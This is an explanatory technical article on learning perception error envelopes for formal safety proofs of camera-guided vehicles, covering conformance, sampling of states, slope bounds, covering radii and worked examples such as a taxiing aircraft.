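# Sampling states and conditions to learn perception error bounds for safety proofs

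## What an error envelope is and why its samples matter

Many autonomous vehicles navigate by camera. A neural network estimates a few quantities from each image, such as the vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, and a controller uses those estimates to steer. Control engineers can prove that a vehicle with known dynamics stays safe, but their methods need a limit on the sensor's error, and a neural network has no built-in limit. An error envelope provides one by giving, for each true position of the vehicle, the set of estimates the network may return there. The safety proof then accounts for every estimate in that set.

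Engineers learn the envelope from samples, which are images taken at places where they know the vehicle's true position. They can take only finitely many images, but the proof's claim covers every position the vehicle can reach, in all the light and weather it may operate in. Whether the samples support that claim depends on where the engineers took them and how many they took.

Analysing the network directly, without samples, requires a description of its possible inputs, and nobody can write down which arrays of pixels look like a runway. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to render images from a given position, then verified the two networks together. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) use the same approach with a more faithful renderer in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying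 Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. The guarantees hold for the images that the renderer can produce, so their value depends on how closely those images match the real camera's. An error envelope leaves out the pixels and relates the true position directly to the estimated one.

### The control loop

The state, written x, collects the variables that the dynamics model tracks, such as position, heading and speed. Anything else that changes the image is a nuisance variable: sun angle, fog, the texture of the road. One setting of all the nuisance variables is an environment, written e, and E is the set of environments in which the system may operate. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the whole loop in one line:

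xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(h(xₜ, e)))

The formula is evaluated from the inside out. At time t the vehicle is in state xₜ and environment e. The perception module h returns an estimate, the controller g converts the estimate into a command such as a steering angle, and the dynamics f give the state one step later, where the next image is taken.

Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, split the function h into two stages. The camera maps the state and environment to an image, and the network maps the image to an estimate. In their lane-keeping example, the state is the car's position and heading on a map, and the estimate is the car's distance from the lane centre and the angle between its heading and the lane. The controller computes the steering angle from those two numbers. Engineers know f and g as formulas or program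 code, but they do not know h this way because they cannot list every nuisance variable or say exactly how each one alters the image. They can only run h on cases and record its outputs.

In their models of the loop, Hsieh and colleagues hold the environment e fixed during a run, while Akinwande and colleagues let lighting and weather change at every step. The second model better suits a day of broken cloud, when the light can change partway through.

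### Conformance and correctness

Let R be a set of states that contains all the allowed starting states and no unsafe ones. An error envelope M assigns to each state x a set M(x) of estimates. In the version that Miao and colleagues use, M must meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** for every state x in R and every environment e in E, the real estimate h(x, e) lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** for every state x in R and every estimate y in M(x), the next state f(x, g(y)) lies in R.

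An envelope that meets both conformance and correctness is a perception contract, and it implies safety. The vehicle starts in R. If it is in R at time t, its estimate is in M(xₜ) by conformance, so its next state is in R by correctness. By induction, the vehicle never leaves R and never reaches an unsafe state. The argument allows e to change between steps, so it also covers weather that changes during the run, provided that it stays within E.

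Each step of the induction uses conformance at the state the vehicle has just entered, so conformance must hold at every reachable state. If the module returns an estimate outside M(x) at even one of them, the next state may lie outside R, and the proof does not cover what follows.

The envelope must hold over the states the vehicle can reach, but engineers need the envelope to compute those states. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) notes this apparent circularity and answers that the first guess at the reachable states can be very crude, as long as it is large enough. Engineers can then use an envelope that holds over this large region to prove that the vehicle stays within a much smaller one.

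Widening the envelope makes conformance easier to achieve but safety harder to prove. An envelope wide enough to admit any estimate conforms trivially, but no controller could be safe while acting on arbitrary estimates. The allowable width also depends on the state. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) give the example of a car in its lane, which can tolerate a large error when it is in the middle and pointing straight ahead, but much less when it is near the edge or at an angle. They also found that a safety argument designed for perfect perception can leave no room for error. One of their arguments required the car to get closer to the centre line at every step. Very near the line, even an excellent network may estimate that the car is on the wrong side, and the requirement fails although the car is in no danger. They solved this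 problem by applying the requirement only when the car was far enough from the line.

Engineers check the two conditions differently. Correctness involves f, g and M, which are all written down, so a program can verify it. Conformance involves the real camera, and Astorga and colleagues argue that no one can prove it formally, because there is no formal description of which images belong to which true state. It can only be tested, which requires labelled images. Researchers acknowledge this openly, but readers can easily miss the gap between definition and practice. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends the two conditions from safety to stability, meaning that the system also converges to its target. Its definition requires conformance for all states and environments, but its learning algorithm aims for conformance in a chosen fraction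 of random cases.

### Why a good average is not enough

Machine learning practitioners usually judge a model by its average error on test data. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) gives a small example in which the average error is zero over the whole region the engineers studied, but the system's state still diverges.

The state is a single number x, with dynamics xₖ₊₁ = a·xₖ + uₖ, where u is the command. Because |a| > 1, the system is unstable, and any deviation from zero grows without a suitable command. The controller adds a term for the reference (the position it should steer towards) and a correction based on the estimated state. Perception is perfect strictly between −r and r, except at one point b. At b, and wherever |x| ≥ r, it returns 0.

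To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, let a = 1.5, r = 10 and b = 4, and let the command be the reference minus the estimate. The reference is 4 for two steps and 0 afterwards. With perfect perception, this controller halves the deviation at each step once the reference is zero.

| Step | Reference | State with the fault at 4 | Estimate | State with perfect perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
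| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 22.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

At step 1 the system is exactly at the faulty point. The estimate should be 4, which would cancel the reference and give a command of 0. The module returns 0 instead, the command is 4, and the next state is 1.5 × 4 + 4 = 10. That is the edge of the region where perception works. From then on the estimate is always 0, the controller applies no correction, and the state grows by half at every step without limit. In general, for a controller without memory, the second state is r and each later one is a times the one before. (The growth formula printed in the paper differs slightly, but the conclusion is the same.)

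A single point has no width, so the average error between −10 and 10 is exactly zero, and test states drawn at random from that interval would miss the fault with probability one. What matters for safety is the largest error at any state the system visits. Dean and Recht express this as a condition on the size of the region in which they know the error. Suppose that the error is at most ε wherever the state is within r of zero, that perfect perception would take the system no further than r_max, and that the loop magnifies perception errors into deviations of the state by a factor of at most s. The guarantee then requires

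r_max + s·ε ≤ r

so that the errors never push the system out of the region where the bound on them holds. In the numerical example the run with perfect perception goes no further than 6, and s is 2, because the effects of past errors halve at each step and 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Any error below (10 − 6)/2 = 2 would have been harmless on this run. The error at the faulty point was 4.

The example is contrived, because its reference steers the system onto the only bad point, and a reference chosen without knowledge of the fault would almost certainly miss it. But a safety proof is meant to hold for every permitted reference, including unlucky ones. Dean and Recht also saw the same kind of runaway in simulations with no planted fault. They trained a simple perception method, which averages the known positions of similar training images, on views from a drone flying circles of 35 to 45 metres in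 radius. The drone then followed an oval course with a shorter half-axis of 38 metres without trouble. When they narrowed that half-axis to 32 metres, the course entered a thinly sampled area, the errors grew, and the drone left the sampled region and lost stability. It briefly regained its perception but did not recover. A simulated car failed even on a course within well-sampled positions, because the training images covered too few headings there.

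### What a sample can answer

A labelled image can help to answer three different questions about the error, each of which rests on its own assumptions.

The simplest question is how large the error is at the sampled states. An engineer finds the error for one state in one environment by running the module on an image and comparing its estimate with the label. This assumes only that the label is right. A single image with an error outside the envelope refutes conformance. An image with an error inside it confirms conformance only for that state and environment, not for a state half a metre to the left or the same state at dusk.

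Images alone cannot show how large the error can be between samples, as the faulty point at b demonstrates. That also requires a slope bound, which limits how much the error can change per unit of distance. Such a bound rules out an isolated fault, because an error of 4 could not drop to zero at the next point. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2020) bases its closed-loop guarantee on smoothness assumptions of this kind, both for the learned perception and for the process that produces the images. These assumptions give a worst-case limit that the induction can use. The slope is the weak point of this approach. Most of the quantities in Dean and Recht's error bound can be computed from the training data, but they single out the smoothness of the map from image to state as difficult to measure.

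To estimate how often the error exceeds a given limit, the engineer draws states and environments at random and counts the cases that exceed it. This requires no smoothness, but the cases met in operation must come from the same distribution as the test cases. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, took this statistical approach because worst-case bounds may need strong assumptions. They compute sets that contain the vehicle's state with a stated confidence, and they let the error bound vary across the state space because, for example, a camera image may blur at high speed.

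The induction needs conformance at every step, so a conformance frequency can't be used in it directly. If a module conforms in 99 percent of cases and its failures are independent, it stays inside its envelope throughout a run of 100 images only about 37 percent of the time. Failures in successive images are rarely independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A module can also leave its envelope without causing an accident. In Li and colleagues' 2023 study of automated landing, the contract had a measured conformance of 92.4 percent, and all 30 simulated landings met the safety requirement, although one strayed outside the computed reachable set.

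### A taxiing aircraft

The later calculations use an invented example in which a camera guides an aircraft taxiing along a runway. The aircraft's state has two variables, the cross-track position (its sideways distance from the centreline) and the heading relative to the runway. The position lies within 10 m of the centreline on either side, and the heading within 30 degrees of straight ahead.

In the example, 3 degrees of heading count as 1 m so that headings and positions can be compared. The 60-degree heading range is then 20 m long, the same as the position range, so the domain is a square with 20 m sides. The distance between two states is the larger of their differences in position and heading. For instance, one aircraft might be 2 m from the centreline with a heading of 6 degrees, and another 5 m from it on the same side with a heading of 0 degrees. Their positions differ by 3 m and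 their headings by the equivalent of 2 m, so the distance between their states is 3 m. The perception error is the distance between the estimated and true states, measured in the same way.

The example uses two more assumed values. With the environment held fixed, the perception error changes by at most 0.2 m per metre of distance between states. The controller tolerates an error of 1.0 m, so an aircraft that starts in any allowed state stays inside the square as long as the error never exceeds that limit. The allowed starting states cannot fill the whole square, because an aircraft 10 m out and pointing 30 degrees outwards will leave it at the next step whatever the controller does.

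This set-up is close to a real benchmark, in which Katz and colleagues studied a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s in a flight simulator. The plane had a camera on its right wing, and a network estimated the same two variables from a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels. The controller multiplies each estimate by a constant and adds the results to get the steering angle, so any misreading directly affects the steering. They took images at 10,000 states drawn uniformly from positions within 11 m of the centreline and headings within 30 degrees. Akinwande and colleagues still use the taxiing task in 2026 to judge how faithfully their renderer reproduces camera images.

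In the invented example, the envelope M(x) contains every estimate within 1.0 m of the true state x, and the engineer must show that the real estimates stay inside it over the whole square. Suppose the estimate from an image taken on the centreline, with the aircraft pointing straight ahead, has an error of 0.4 m. Under the slope bound, the error can rise by at most 0.2 m for each metre away from that state, so it cannot exceed 1.0 m at any state within 3 m of it.

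## Choosing which states to sample and getting labelled images there

The images should cover the reachable set, which contains every state the closed-loop system can enter from its allowed starting states. Engineers must choose where to take the images before they can compute that set, because the computation needs the error bounds learned from these images.

### Starting from a crude region

The way out of this circle is to guess a region, learn the envelope there and then check the guess:

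1. Choose an outer region that is probably large enough, such as the whole 20 m square in the taxiing example.
2. Collect labelled images throughout the region and learn an envelope from them.
3. Compute the reachable set, allowing the module to return any estimate in the envelope at each step.
4. Check that the reachable set lies inside the outer region.
5. If it does not, enlarge the region and return to step 2, or tighten the controller and return to step 3.

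The check in step 4 is enough, by the same induction as before. If the whole computed set lies inside the region, the envelope holds at every state the aircraft enters. Li and colleagues assume in their 2023 safety theorem that the region contains all the reachable states. The check proves this assumption, as long as the module conforms throughout the region. If the computed set crosses the region's boundary at some step, the sets computed for later steps are meaningless, because they rely on the envelope where no data supports it.

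Enlarging the region does not always help. In the unstable one-variable system from the previous section, perfect perception takes the state no further than 6, and the loop doubles perception errors. Suppose the largest error within a radius of 10 is 2.5. The state can then reach 6 + 2 × 2.5 = 11, which is outside the region. The engineer enlarges the radius to 12, takes new images and finds a largest error of 2.8. The state can now reach 11.6, so the check succeeds. If the largest error had been 3.5, the state could have reached 13 and the check would have failed again. Enlarging the region helps only if the largest error rises by less than 0.5 for each unit added to the radius.

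Tightening the controller may take less work than collecting new images. The original controller subtracts the estimate from the reference. If it subtracts 1.5 times the estimate instead, it cancels a deviation in a single step. With perfect perception, the state then goes no further than 4, and the magnification falls to 1.5. With the original error of 2.5, the state stays within 4 + 1.5 × 2.5 = 7.75, so the first region is large enough without new images. Alternatively, a run-time safeguard could keep the vehicle from leaving the region.

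Li and colleagues automated a related loop that compares the reachable set with the safety requirement. If part of the set lies outside the requirement, their algorithm splits the starting states into smaller groups, removes environments in which the module performs badly and learns a new envelope. For their landing aircraft, the algorithm found a proof after 12 rounds when starting heights spanned 4 m and starting distances from the runway spanned 10 m. When these ranges were 40 m and 30 m, it instead found a group of starting states and environments from which all 30 simulated landings broke the requirement.

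### Reducing the number of coordinates

Most vehicles have more than two state variables, and covering all of them takes many images. Engineers can often leave some variables out of the envelope.

In *VISION-SLS*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) designed controllers that allow for a learned bound on the perception error. Their simulated car has four state variables: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. They fitted the error bound as a third-degree polynomial in the two position variables alone, which reduces the number of coefficients in a full polynomial from 35 to 10. Their simulated quadrotor has ten state variables, but its error bound is a fourth-degree polynomial in only the three position variables and two tilt angles. This reduces the number of coefficients from 1,001 to 126.

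A bound with few coefficients can be fitted to few images. In the car task, a bound fitted to 50 labelled images covered the error at 91.4 percent of 500 random test states. With 500 images the coverage was 99 percent, and with 1,500 it was still 99 percent. (Training the perception network itself took 300,000 images.)

Leaving out speed means assuming that it does not affect the error. A long exposure blurs the view from a fast vehicle, and processing delay makes the estimate out of date by an amount that grows with speed. Katz and colleagues' Cessna taxied at 5 m/s, so it would move half a metre during a 0.1-second delay. At a heading of 30 degrees, that would shift it a quarter of a metre sideways. It is safer to treat an omitted state variable as a nuisance variable, which means that the envelope does not depend on it but the images must still span its range. If all the images come from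 one speed, the envelope holds only for that speed.

Relative coordinates can also shorten the list. A car's position and heading on a map take three coordinates. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) assumes a straight road, which lets it replace these with the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. The taxiing example also leaves out the distance travelled along the runway, which assumes that the runway looks much the same along its whole length. Touchdown markings or new asphalt would change the image without changing either coordinate, so the engineer should take images from one end of the runway to the other. On a bend, the same offset and heading produce a different view of the lines ahead, so Miao and colleagues collected data on straight lanes and on lanes that curved left and right.

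The choice of reference frame can determine how long the data remain useful. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) studied a quadcopter that locates its landing pad by camera. They expressed positions relative to the camera instead of the room, so that their error sets would still work if someone turned the camera from facing forward to facing down. This assumes that the pad looks the same from a given relative position wherever it is in the room, which would not be true if one corner were badly lit.

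Engineers can also keep all the coordinates and sample a smaller region around a reference path. If the taxiing aircraft stays within 2 m of the centreline and 6 degrees of straight ahead, its states fill only 4 percent of the area of the full square. This assumes that the controller holds the aircraft there, which step 4 must confirm. Leeman and colleagues tested their method on a small wheeled robot in an office, using a perception network trained on 1,096 labelled images. A constant error bound covered 99.8 percent of the errors along the planned path, and three real runs stayed inside the computed sets. They caution that their calibrated bounds are most reliable near the data used to fit them, so the 99.8 percent applies to that path and not to the rest of the office.

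### Sampling a box evenly

Astorga and colleagues collected their images in Gazebo, a robot simulator. They chose a car's position and heading uniformly at random, keeping the car within 1.2 m of the centre of a 4 m lane and its heading within 15 degrees of the lane's direction. They also varied the number of lanes (two, four or six) and the light (day or dawn). They ran LaneNet, a lane-detection network, on each image and got 24,144 pairs of true and estimated values. For a farm robot that drives between crop rows 76 cm apart, they used five simulated fields, including corn at three stages of growth, and collected 7,733 pairs.

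They then tested the learned contracts on images from complete simulated drives, 800 of 20 seconds for the car and 400 of 10 seconds for the robot. Each drive supplied at least 200 new pairs. A contract classified a pair correctly if it accepted an estimate that preserved the safety condition or rejected one that broke it. The researchers had divided the states into regions and called a region safe if every training image in it preserved the condition. The results below are for the relaxed safety condition, which exempts a vehicle already near the centre line, and the ranges cover two forms of contract.

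| System | Correct in safe regions | Correct in unsafe regions |
|---|---|---|
| Car in lane | 99.9% | 79.6–88.6% |
| Robot between crop rows | 100% | 83.3–99.5% |

Contracts learned from evenly spread images generalised very well to complete drives in regions where perception had been reliable. They did less well in regions where perception had sometimes failed, such as when the car was far from the lane centre and pointing away from it. The drives used the same simulator as the training, so they are weak evidence about real roads and fields.

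The safety condition for the car also allows states outside the sampled box. Under this condition, √(d² + ψ²) must not grow from one step to the next unless it is already small. Here d is the distance from the lane centre in metres and ψ is the heading error in radians. The value is 1.23 for a car that starts in a corner of the box, 1.2 m from the centre and 15 degrees off, but also for a car on the centre line that points 70 degrees off. No training image came from anywhere near that heading. The car may never turn so far in practice, but a complete proof would have to show this with a check like the one in step 4.

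### Sampling along trajectories

Sampling states evenly suits a perception module whose estimate depends only on the current image, but the racing drone in Li and colleagues' study also uses earlier images. The drone flies through a series of gates, and its state has 12 variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. The perception module estimates the drone's position and yaw (the direction it faces) with a particle filter, which keeps a set of candidate states. At each step, the filter moves the candidates forward using the dynamics model, then selects those that fit the new image. The estimate may therefore improve during the flight, and rapid turns can affect its accuracy.

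Li and colleagues sampled states along the drone's reference path, using a simulator that renders photorealistic views of their laboratory. They wanted the data to resemble what the filter receives when the drone follows that path. Random points in a 12-dimensional box would have included many combinations of speed, tilt and rotation that the drone never reaches on its course. Images from those points would also have had no flight history, so they would not have shown how the filter performs in flight.

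The resulting envelope depends on the path. The formula for the control loop treats the estimate as a function of the current state and environment, but the filter can give different estimates at the same state after different histories. If the engineers change the controller or move a gate, the histories change, and the old envelope may no longer hold. Tightening the controller without collecting new images, as step 5 of the procedure allows, is therefore unsafe for a module with memory.

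Because the module was highly sensitive, Li and colleagues aimed for a conformance of only 70 percent. Using a formula for random sampling, they calculated that they needed at least 5,756 samples. The learned envelope had a conformance of 72.4 percent on the training data. They then simulated 20 flights from random starting states. All 20 stayed inside the computed reachable set, and 93.6 percent of the estimates made during the flights conformed to the envelope. The starting positions all lay within a cube only 2 cm wide, so the flights tested a narrow range of approaches.

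### What a conformance rate measures

The drone's module and envelope were the same in both measurements, but the rates differ by 21 percentage points. A conformance rate is the probability that h(x, e) lies in M(x) when x and e come from a particular distribution, so it can change when the distribution does. Li and colleagues took both sets of data near the same path, but the distributions evidently differed. The difference in rates was smaller for the landing aircraft, where conformance was 92.4 percent on the original samples and 98.6 percent on about 30,000 estimates from simulated landings.

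The 72.4 percent is also partly a design choice. Li and colleagues set the width of the envelope by quantile regression, which fits a curve so that a chosen fraction of the data falls below it. They chose 72 percent, so the training figure was almost certain to be close to that.

In the taxiing example, the two kinds of sampling can give very different rates. Suppose the module always conforms within 5 m of the centreline but only 60 percent of the time further out. An even sample of the square has half its states in each zone, so the measured rate is 80 percent. An aircraft under good control might spend 95 percent of its time in the inner zone, and images from its runs would then give a rate of 98 percent. The higher rate describes routine taxiing fairly, but it comes almost entirely from states where the aircraft is in little danger. If a strong gust pushes the aircraft 7 m off the centreline,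 the relevant rate is 60 percent.

Hsieh and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2021 about the match rates in their lane-keeping study, which they measured on evenly distributed states and environments. They wrote that nobody can interpret such a rate as the probability that the system is safe without knowing how the sampling distribution relates to the real one. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) presents a method that builds a model of perception from sample runs, derives a safety guarantee from the model, and then separately validates the guarantee for the deployment setting.

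Data from a safe controller may also miss the states that matter most. Miao and colleagues ran one in a driving simulator for three hours, in 20 weather settings, and recorded 5,000 pairs of true state and estimate. From these they learned a reverse envelope, which maps each estimate to a set of states the car might be in. Their system acts on the most dangerous state in that set. The set contained the true state in 91.2 percent of test cases. Uncorrected perception had led to a collision or a lane departure in 45 driving scenarios, and the correction made 33 of them safe. In the other 12, the true state had at some point fallen outside the set. Miao and colleagues attribute this to the general limits of learning from data, not to their choice of runs. However, a safe controller rarely brings a car close to the edge of its lane or the vehicle in front, so its runs probably contain few of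 the situations where the correction is most needed.

Engineers can reduce this problem by choosing varied runs. Sun and colleagues programmed their quadcopter to fly preset paths that covered diverse positions and velocities. For the taxiing aircraft, a pilot could start some runs well off the centreline and at an angle, then let the controller bring the aircraft back.

### Where the true states come from

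A simulator supplies the exact true state, because it uses that state to draw the image. Engineers can also place a simulated vehicle wherever they like, which makes it easy to sample states evenly. But the images are artificial, so the errors on real camera images may be different.

On a real vehicle, the label has to come from a more accurate instrument than the perception module. Hsieh and colleagues suggest satellite positioning for cars. A satellite receiver gives a position on the map, so engineers also need a survey of the lane or runway to convert it into a distance from the centreline, and any survey error adds to the receiver's error. Astorga and colleagues point out that checking a contract during real operation requires a place where special sensors can measure the true position and heading. This limits where engineers can collect real data, and an airport with such sensors may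 not look like those where the aircraft will operate.

Sun and colleagues worked in a room 6 m long, 6 m wide and 3 m high, where a motion-capture system tracked the quadcopter. They measured the position of the landing pad beforehand and recorded 5,000 samples. The main source of error was timing, because the system combined the camera's view of the pad with the quadcopter's position from motion capture, and the two instruments were not synchronised. Enlarging the camera's buffer, which holds images waiting for processing, made the images lag further behind. The learned set did not contain the pad's true position in 0.19 percent of measurements with a buffer size of 1, as in training, compared with 11.05 percent with a buffer size of 5. The camera took 60 images per second, so if each extra place in the buffer delays the image by one frame, the added delay is about 67 milliseconds. A quadcopter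 moving at 1 m/s travels almost 7 cm in that time, and the target area for landing was only 10 cm wide.

In that experiment the delay was part of the perception system, so the envelope had to include it. If engineers use the second instrument only to label images, a similar delay makes the labels wrong, so the engineers must widen the envelope. Suppose each label in the taxiing example may be up to 0.1 m from the true state, which means 0.1 m of position or 0.3 degrees of heading. An image with a measured error of 0.4 m may then have a true error of 0.5 m. The aircraft may also have been 0.1 m from the labelled state, which adds up to 0.02 m under the slope bound of 0.2 m per metre. So at a distance of r metres from the labelled state, the error is at most 0.52 + 0.2r metres. It stays within the 1.0 m tolerance up to 2.4 m away, compared with 3 m for a perfect label.

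This calculation requires a limit on the label error, which can be hard to establish if the same instrument also labelled the network's training images. If a satellite receiver always places the aircraft 0.5 m too far to the left, the network learns to do the same. The estimates then agree with the labels, so the measured errors look small even though every estimate is half a metre off. Engineers can detect this offset by comparing some of the labels with an independent measurement, such as one made with a tape measure while the aircraft is parked.

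## How close grid points must be and what each dimension costs

When the slope of the error is bounded, each labelled image limits the error around it, but this limit gets weaker with distance. The farther apart the images are, the more error the proof must allow for between them.

### From one image to the whole region

Let ε(x) be the perception error at state x in one fixed environment. A slope bound L means that, for any two states x and x′ in the domain,

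|ε(x) − ε(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

where d is the distance between the states. If an engineer has measured the error at a state x₁, the error at any other state x satisfies

ε(x) ≤ ε(x₁) + L · d(x, x₁)

So the error anywhere is at most the error at the nearest sample plus the slope bound times the distance to that sample. The greatest distance from any point of the domain to its nearest sample is the covering radius, written ρ. Since no state is further than ρ from a sample,

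largest error anywhere ≤ largest sampled error + L · ρ

*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) uses this inequality to bound the error of a learned model of a robot's motion. The inequality also holds for perception errors, for the same reason. In the paper's one-variable example, the largest error at the training points is 0.116, the slope bound is 0.192 and the covering radius is 0.363, so the error is at most 0.116 + 0.192 × 0.363 = 0.186 over the whole interval.

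In the taxiing example, the slope bound is 0.2 m per metre and the controller tolerates an error of 1.0 m. The engineer divides the 20 m square into 400 cells, each covering 1 m of position and 3 degrees of heading, and takes one image at the centre of each cell. Distance is the larger of the differences in position and heading, so every point in a cell is within 0.5 m of its centre. With this covering radius, the error at any point can exceed the error at the nearest image by at most 0.1 m. If no sampled error exceeds 0.9 m and the slope bound is correct, the error stays within 1.0 m over the whole square, and the 400 images prove conformance in this one environment.

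Other spacings give different trade-offs:

| Spacing | Images | Possible rise between images | Largest sampled error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 16 | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |
| 2 m | 100 | 0.20 m | 0.80 m |
| 1 m | 400 | 0.10 m | 0.90 m |
| 0.5 m | 1,600 | 0.05 m | 0.95 m |
| 0.1 m | 40,000 | 0.01 m | 0.99 m |

If the module's sampled errors never exceed 0.5 m, 16 images are enough. Going from 400 images to 40,000 raises the allowed error by only 9 cm, so beyond a certain point improving the module makes more sense than taking more images. The 0.1 m label error from the previous section also lowers the largest measured error allowed on the 1 m grid from 0.90 m to 0.78 m.

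If a sampled error on the 1 m grid were 0.95 m, the error might reach 1.05 m at a corner of that cell. The proof would then fail there without more closely spaced images, even though the envelope might still be correct.

No other arrangement achieves a covering radius of 0.5 m with fewer images, because each image covers a 1 m by 1 m square and the domain has an area of 400 m². The inequality also can't be tightened without further assumptions, because an error that rises by 0.2 m per metre in every direction from each sample would satisfy the slope bound and reach the limit.

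### What random positions cost

Engineers often sample states at random, partly because random samples also support statistical claims. Random sampling needs many more images than a grid to reach the same covering radius, because some samples land close together while other areas stay empty.

We can find a sufficient number by dividing the square into 1,600 cells with sides of 0.5 m. If every cell contains at least one image, every state has an image within 0.5 m. A random image misses a given cell with probability 1 − 1/1,600, so N images all miss it with probability (1 − 1/1,600)ᴺ, which is less than e^(−N/1,600). The probability that any of the 1,600 cells is empty is at most 1,600 times this. This bound falls to 0.1 percent when N is about 22,900, so 23,000 random images give the same covering radius as the 400-image grid with 99.9 percent confidence.

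The calculation is only slightly conservative. The corners of the square are the hardest states to cover, because only a quarter of the area around each one lies inside the domain. Covering just the four corners with 99.9 percent confidence takes about 13,300 images. Katz and colleagues' taxiing benchmark used 10,000 states drawn uniformly from a slightly larger domain. If that domain were divided into 1,760 cells of this size, about six would be empty on average.

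Taking one image anywhere in each of the 1,600 cells requires fewer images. This guarantees the covering radius without relying on chance, and it suits a real vehicle, which can rarely stop at an exact grid point.

If the engineer only needs a limit on the largest error, about 11,000 random images are enough. The error is largest at some fixed but unknown state, and each random image has a probability of at least 1/1,600 of landing within 0.5 m of it. After 11,050 images, the probability that none has landed that close is below 0.1 percent. If at least one has, the largest sampled error is at most 0.1 m below the true maximum. The engineer must finish training the module before drawing these images, because further training could change which state has the largest error. *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (Kazemi, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) applies a more general theorem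 of this kind to systems with unknown dynamics, and requires every sampled case to meet its constraint with a margin equal to a slope bound times a radius.

### Slope bounds around training images

The taxiing example assumes one slope bound for the whole square. Dean and colleagues make a weaker assumption about the area around each training image. Let e(x) be the perception error as a vector, with one entry for each estimated quantity. The error is slope-bounded around a training state x_d, with slope S and radius r, if

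‖e(x) − e(x_d)‖ ≤ S · ‖x − x_d‖ for every x within r of x_d

This compares each state only with the training state at the centre, whereas a Lipschitz constant limits the difference in error between every pair of states in the ball. If S is 0.2, the error at states 2 m from the training state can change abruptly from one state to the next, as long as it stays within 0.4 m of the error at the training state.

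Each training image then has a safe ball around it. If its error is E and the tolerance is γ, the error stays within the tolerance up to a distance of (γ − E)/S or r, whichever is smaller. For the taxiing image with an error of 0.4 m, the radius is 3 m, as before. If the error were 0.9 m, the radius would be only 0.5 m. The engineer can rely on perception anywhere inside these balls, which do not have to fill the whole domain.

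To estimate S, Dean and colleagues take many extra images around each training image and find the steepest slope from the centre to any of them. The true maximum may lie between the extra images, so they add a margin:

S ≤ Ŝ · (1 + c/τ) + L · c/τ

Here Ŝ is the steepest observed slope, c is the covering radius of the extra images and L is a Lipschitz constant for the error near the training state. The formula also assumes that the steepest slope occurs at least a distance τ from the centre. It works because some extra image lies within c of the steepest point, so the errors at the two points differ by at most L · c. Dividing this difference by a distance of at least τ limits its effect on the slope.

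In the taxiing example, suppose each ball has a radius of 0.5 m and the extra images are 0.1 m apart, so c is 0.05 m. Each ball then needs 100 extra images, or 40,000 for all 400 training images. With Ŝ = 0.11, τ = 0.25 m and L = 0.3, the formula gives S ≤ 0.192, just under the assumed 0.2.

This calculation needs L as an input, so it can tighten a known slope bound but cannot produce one from data alone. An engineer who already trusts L = 0.3 could apply that bound directly to the original 400 images, which would put the possible rise between images at 0.15 m. The 40,000 extra images reduce that by about 5 cm, to 0.096 m. If the engineer used them as a grid with L = 0.3, the possible rise would be 0.015 m. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that a Lipschitz constant is a stronger condition than a slope bound and takes additional smoothness assumptions to estimate.

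They also show how a controller can keep the system near its training data. Let D be the greatest distance the system moves from the data, and let δ be the distance it would move with perfect perception. If E is now the largest training error and the loop magnifies perception errors by at most s, then

D ≤ δ + s · (E + S · D)

The distance appears on both sides because moving away from the data increases the error, which pushes the system further away. If s · S is less than 1, this feedback converges and D is at most (δ + s · E)/(1 − s · S). With δ = 0.5 m, s = 2, E = 0.4 m and S = 0.2, the system stays within 2.17 m of its data and the error never exceeds 0.83 m. The slope bound must therefore hold up to at least 2.17 m from each training image.

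Dean and colleagues prove that s · S must stay below 1 for some systems. When s · S reaches 1 in these systems, there is an error function that obeys the slope bound but prevents the system from settling at its target.

### Bounding the error around a planned path

A more distant sample can give a lower limit on the error than the nearest one. For example, a taxiing state might have one sample 0.2 m away with an error of 0.8 m and another 0.8 m away with an error of 0.3 m. The nearer sample limits the error to 0.84 m and the further one to 0.46 m. Both limits are valid, so the engineer can use the lower one. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021) takes the minimum over all training points in this way for learned dynamics. It restricts the result to a union of balls around the data, where it has estimated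 the slope.

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022), in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, apply the idea to perception. Their robots follow planned paths but may stray from them, so the bound must hold throughout a tube around the path that contains every state the robot might reach. They offer three bounds:

- The constant bound is a single limit for the whole domain. It works well if the error is similar everywhere, but one bad spot raises it for every path.
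- The nearest-sample bound takes the lowest limit that any sample gives at the planned state, then adds the slope bound times the radius of the tube. It ignores bad spots elsewhere but grows with the tube, even if the error is the same throughout.
- The local-maximum bound takes the largest sampled error inside the tube and adds a fixed buffer for the gaps between samples.

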